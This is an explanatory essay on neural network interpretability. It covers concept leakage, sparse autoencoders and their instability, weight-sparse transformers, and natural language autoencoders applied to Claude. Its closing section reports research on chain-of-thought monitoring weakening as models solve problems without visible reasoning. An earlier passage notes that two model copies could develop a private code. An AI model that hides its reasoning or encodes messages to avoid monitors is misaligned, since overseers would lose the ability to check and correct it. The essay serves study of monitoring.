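The last layer can tell A from B by whether the score is above 0.9, which has nothing to do with red wings. The concept still looks well learned, because all four scores are on the correct side of 0.5. Training favours scores that separate the species, because they lower the loss on the decision and barely raise the loss on the concept. The explanation "red wings" is the same for both species, so it can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. Corrections also stop working. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of species B has red wings and sets the score to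 1, the model changes its answer to A.

This is much like the selectors that revealed the answer through their choice of inputs. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described the problem in 2021, called it information leakage, and found that the obvious fixes did not fully work. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the code in the table, but a model with many concepts can still use combinations of them as a code. A safer design trains the last layer on the true concept labels, so it cannot learn the code. This usually loses some accuracy, and the loss is a rough measure of how much the named concepts leave out.

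### A sparse last layer

Naming concepts in advance is impractical for a network that must recognise a thousand kinds of object. In 2021, Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Madry replaced only the last layer of a trained network with one that had few non-zero weights. They fitted the new layer with a combination of the lasso and ridge penalties, so that each class depends on a short list of the network's own learned features. Many image networks compute about 2,000 such features, so a last layer for a thousand classes would ordinarily have about two million weights. They reported that the sparse versions remained highly accurate and helped people find misleading patterns that the networks relied on.

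This makes only the last step readable. The features come from the earlier layers, which are as dense as before. A person has to guess what each feature means by looking at the images that activate it most, which works only if the feature has one meaning.

### Three concepts in two units

Researchers found units in image networks that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. The most famous, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents each concept as a direction (a pattern of activity across units) and can therefore represent more concepts than it has units.

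Here is an invented example with two units and three concepts:

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so nobody could give it a sensible label. But when only one concept is present, later layers can identify it exactly. When two are present, the signals partly cancel, and when all three are present, they cancel completely. Superposition therefore works when most concepts are absent most of the time, as in text and photographs, where any one sentence or picture is about very few things.

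### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover the concepts from the units. It is a second, smaller model that receives the activity h of one layer and rewrites it as a longer list of features f, most of which should be zero:

f = max(0, Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀf

Each row of M is one feature's direction. This simple version, in which the same matrix encodes and decodes, is the one that Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, apply to data in tables. Training minimises

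‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity, and the second penalizes active features. Each direction must have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

Reconstruction alone would not single out the right directions. In the example with two units, four features that record unit 1 up, unit 1 down, unit 2 up and unit 2 down could reproduce every row perfectly. Three features along the directions of A, B and C could also reproduce every case with one concept. The sparsity penalty differs between these two dictionaries. For B or C, it is 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 in the first dictionary and 1 in the second, while for A it is 1 in both. If the concepts usually appear one at a time, the second dictionary has the lower total penalty, and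 its features are the concepts.

The result changes if A and B usually appear together. Their joint activity, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a single feature in that direction incurs a penalty of 1, compared with 2 for separate A and B features. Training would then favor a feature for the pair. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on which concepts occur together in its training data and how many features it has room for, as well as on the network it is supposed to explain.

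### Named features for data in tables

Tables are a good place to test SAEs because the original inputs have names. XNNTab, built by Elhadri and colleagues, trains an ordinary network and then an SAE on its last hidden layer. It then retrains the output weights on the reconstructed activity. Because these weights and the SAE's decoder both compute weighted sums, XNNTab can merge them, which makes the decision a weighted sum of SAE features. To name a feature, a program finds the training cases that activate it strongly and searches for a rule that describes them, such as "unmarried, aged 34 or under, with little education".

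The scores below are macro F1, which averages over the classes a measure combining missed cases and false alarms. Higher is better.

| Data set | XNNTab | Ordinary network | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Active features per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 3.3 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 19 |
| Adult income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 28.7 |
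| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 32 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 115 |

Using the SAE barely reduced accuracy, which is a good result, especially for gestures, where the simple models did badly. It is less clear that the decisions are readable. A spam decision involves about ten conditions (3.3 features with three conditions each), far fewer than the 58 inputs. But a credit decision involves about 55 conditions, more than the 21 inputs, and logistic regression scores just as well.

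The names are also incomplete. Elhadri and colleagues required rules that never include a case outside the group, so the rules miss many cases inside it. On the income data, the rules they list cover between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate the feature. Some features have no rule but still contribute to the decision. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that these descriptions come after training and are not always complete.

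### Does an SAE find what the network uses?

In language models, a feature's name usually comes from the texts that activate it. To test whether readable features show that a model has learned something, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs in 2025 on language models with random weights. An automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, but it still produces different activity for different words, so an SAE can find a feature for a word such as "cat". Because readable features can come from the text alone, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the effect of switching a feature off, before concluding that the model uses the feature.

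SAEs trained on the same network also differ in the features they find. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activity, but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features in one large case. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million word fragments with one trained on 500 million. On Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 2% of the features learned from 5 million fragments had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data had nearly as good reconstructions, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that another run would find the same features.

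The 29% looks low, but even two SAEs with the full data might not match much better if they started from different weights. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the features agree in the long run under four conditions:

- Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
- There is enough data for the measured loss to approach the true one.
- Training finds the best solution.
- Only one set of features is best, apart from the order in which they are listed.

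The last condition is doubtful for real networks, because several dictionaries may be almost equally good. Other research that Ghosh and colleagues review suggests that this disagreement is less serious than it sounds. The unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, and different SAEs describe much the same overall space in different ways. This is more reassuring for someone summarising a layer's activity than for an auditor who wants to report that "feature 4,071 caused the refusal".

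Even a stable feature can have a misleading name. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe both what activates a feature and what the model tends to write when someone strengthens it. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature would therefore usually leave out its effect on the model's output. Most of these judgements came from language models, though two human experts agreed with over 90% of the agent's pass or fail scores on a sample of 40 features.

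### A dispute about shared units

SAEs are necessary only if the network's own units are hard to interpret, and Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now doubts that these units are. He helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and believes that he and others misread it. Almost no units in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 seemed to have a clear meaning. He found that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data.

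He makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of the units had one main role, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, a project he started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's units as interpretable. He argues that much of what looks like a mixture of meanings is a unit extending its original role. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

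This is a working hypothesis, and Cammarata says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how much weak activity is included. Weak activity may not matter much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites a second Goodfire article reporting that removing the weakest 92% of unit activity raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters adds that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A small average increase in loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations, just as a random sample of loan applicants can miss the few whose postcode matters.

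### Networks with almost no connections

Researchers can train a network in a way that limits how tangled it becomes, instead of untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. The models were transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones.

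Training started with an ordinary dense network. After every step, the program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many units. A milder limit allowed about a quarter of the units to be active at a time.

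To find out how a model does something, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it:

1. Give every unit and channel a switch. Switching one off fixes its activity at its average over the training text.
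2. Train the switches, with the weights fixed, to minimise the loss on the task plus a charge for every switch left on.
3. Stop at the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

This applies the input selection of earlier methods to the inside of the network. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits found in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

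The circuit for matching quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two quantities for each word fragment. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first quantity to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents this as the exact algorithm a person might write.

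Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With ten fragments of text, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. But if a list with two open brackets is 40 fragments long, the average is only 0.05, and the model would wrongly close only one. Long lists did cause this error in the real model, and also in dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected error from a description of the mechanism is stronger evidence for that description than a plausible label is, and an auditor would hope to find errors this way.

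Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. The quotation task uses nine of the 41 connections between its circuit's four main parts and the rest of the network, and some of those parts have other roles in other texts.

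Fixing units at their average can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, just as hiding inputs can. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units this way is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

To study dense models, the researchers trained sparse models alongside them, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. Changing the "quotation type" signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to write the other quotation mark. This worked less well on a second task, and both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

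One follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. Most of these weights are zero, so they do nothing and need no explanation, but a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained too.

### Translating activity into text

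The newest approach describes a model's activity in sentences rather than with a fixed list of features. One way to do this is to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity, as *LatentQA* does. This training requires examples in which researchers already know what the activity contains.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. They start with two copies of the model under study, which was one of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy receives the activity h at a single point in a text and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both for a small average error:

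‖h − reconstruction from the description‖²

The descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity, up from 30% to 40% at the start of this training. The text replaces the SAE's short list of features and can express things that no dictionary has an entry for.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, as selectors and predictors did. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised descriptions that drifted from normal language. The descriptions stayed readable but sometimes contain false details. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring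 points in the text.

They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. An early version of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not.

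Simpler tools describe a model's internal state in single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. These can include intermediate steps that never appear in the model's answer.

### Large models in late 2026

A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and two of the largest teams in the field have moved away from seeking one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that should help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also writes that the need to improve,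 evaluate and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity has become more urgent.

Understanding what happens inside the network is urgent partly because an easier way to monitor models is in decline. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would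 take the student about six minutes.

In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. The trend is likely to continue, because models seem to get better at reasoning without writing as they improve overall. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, found that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.
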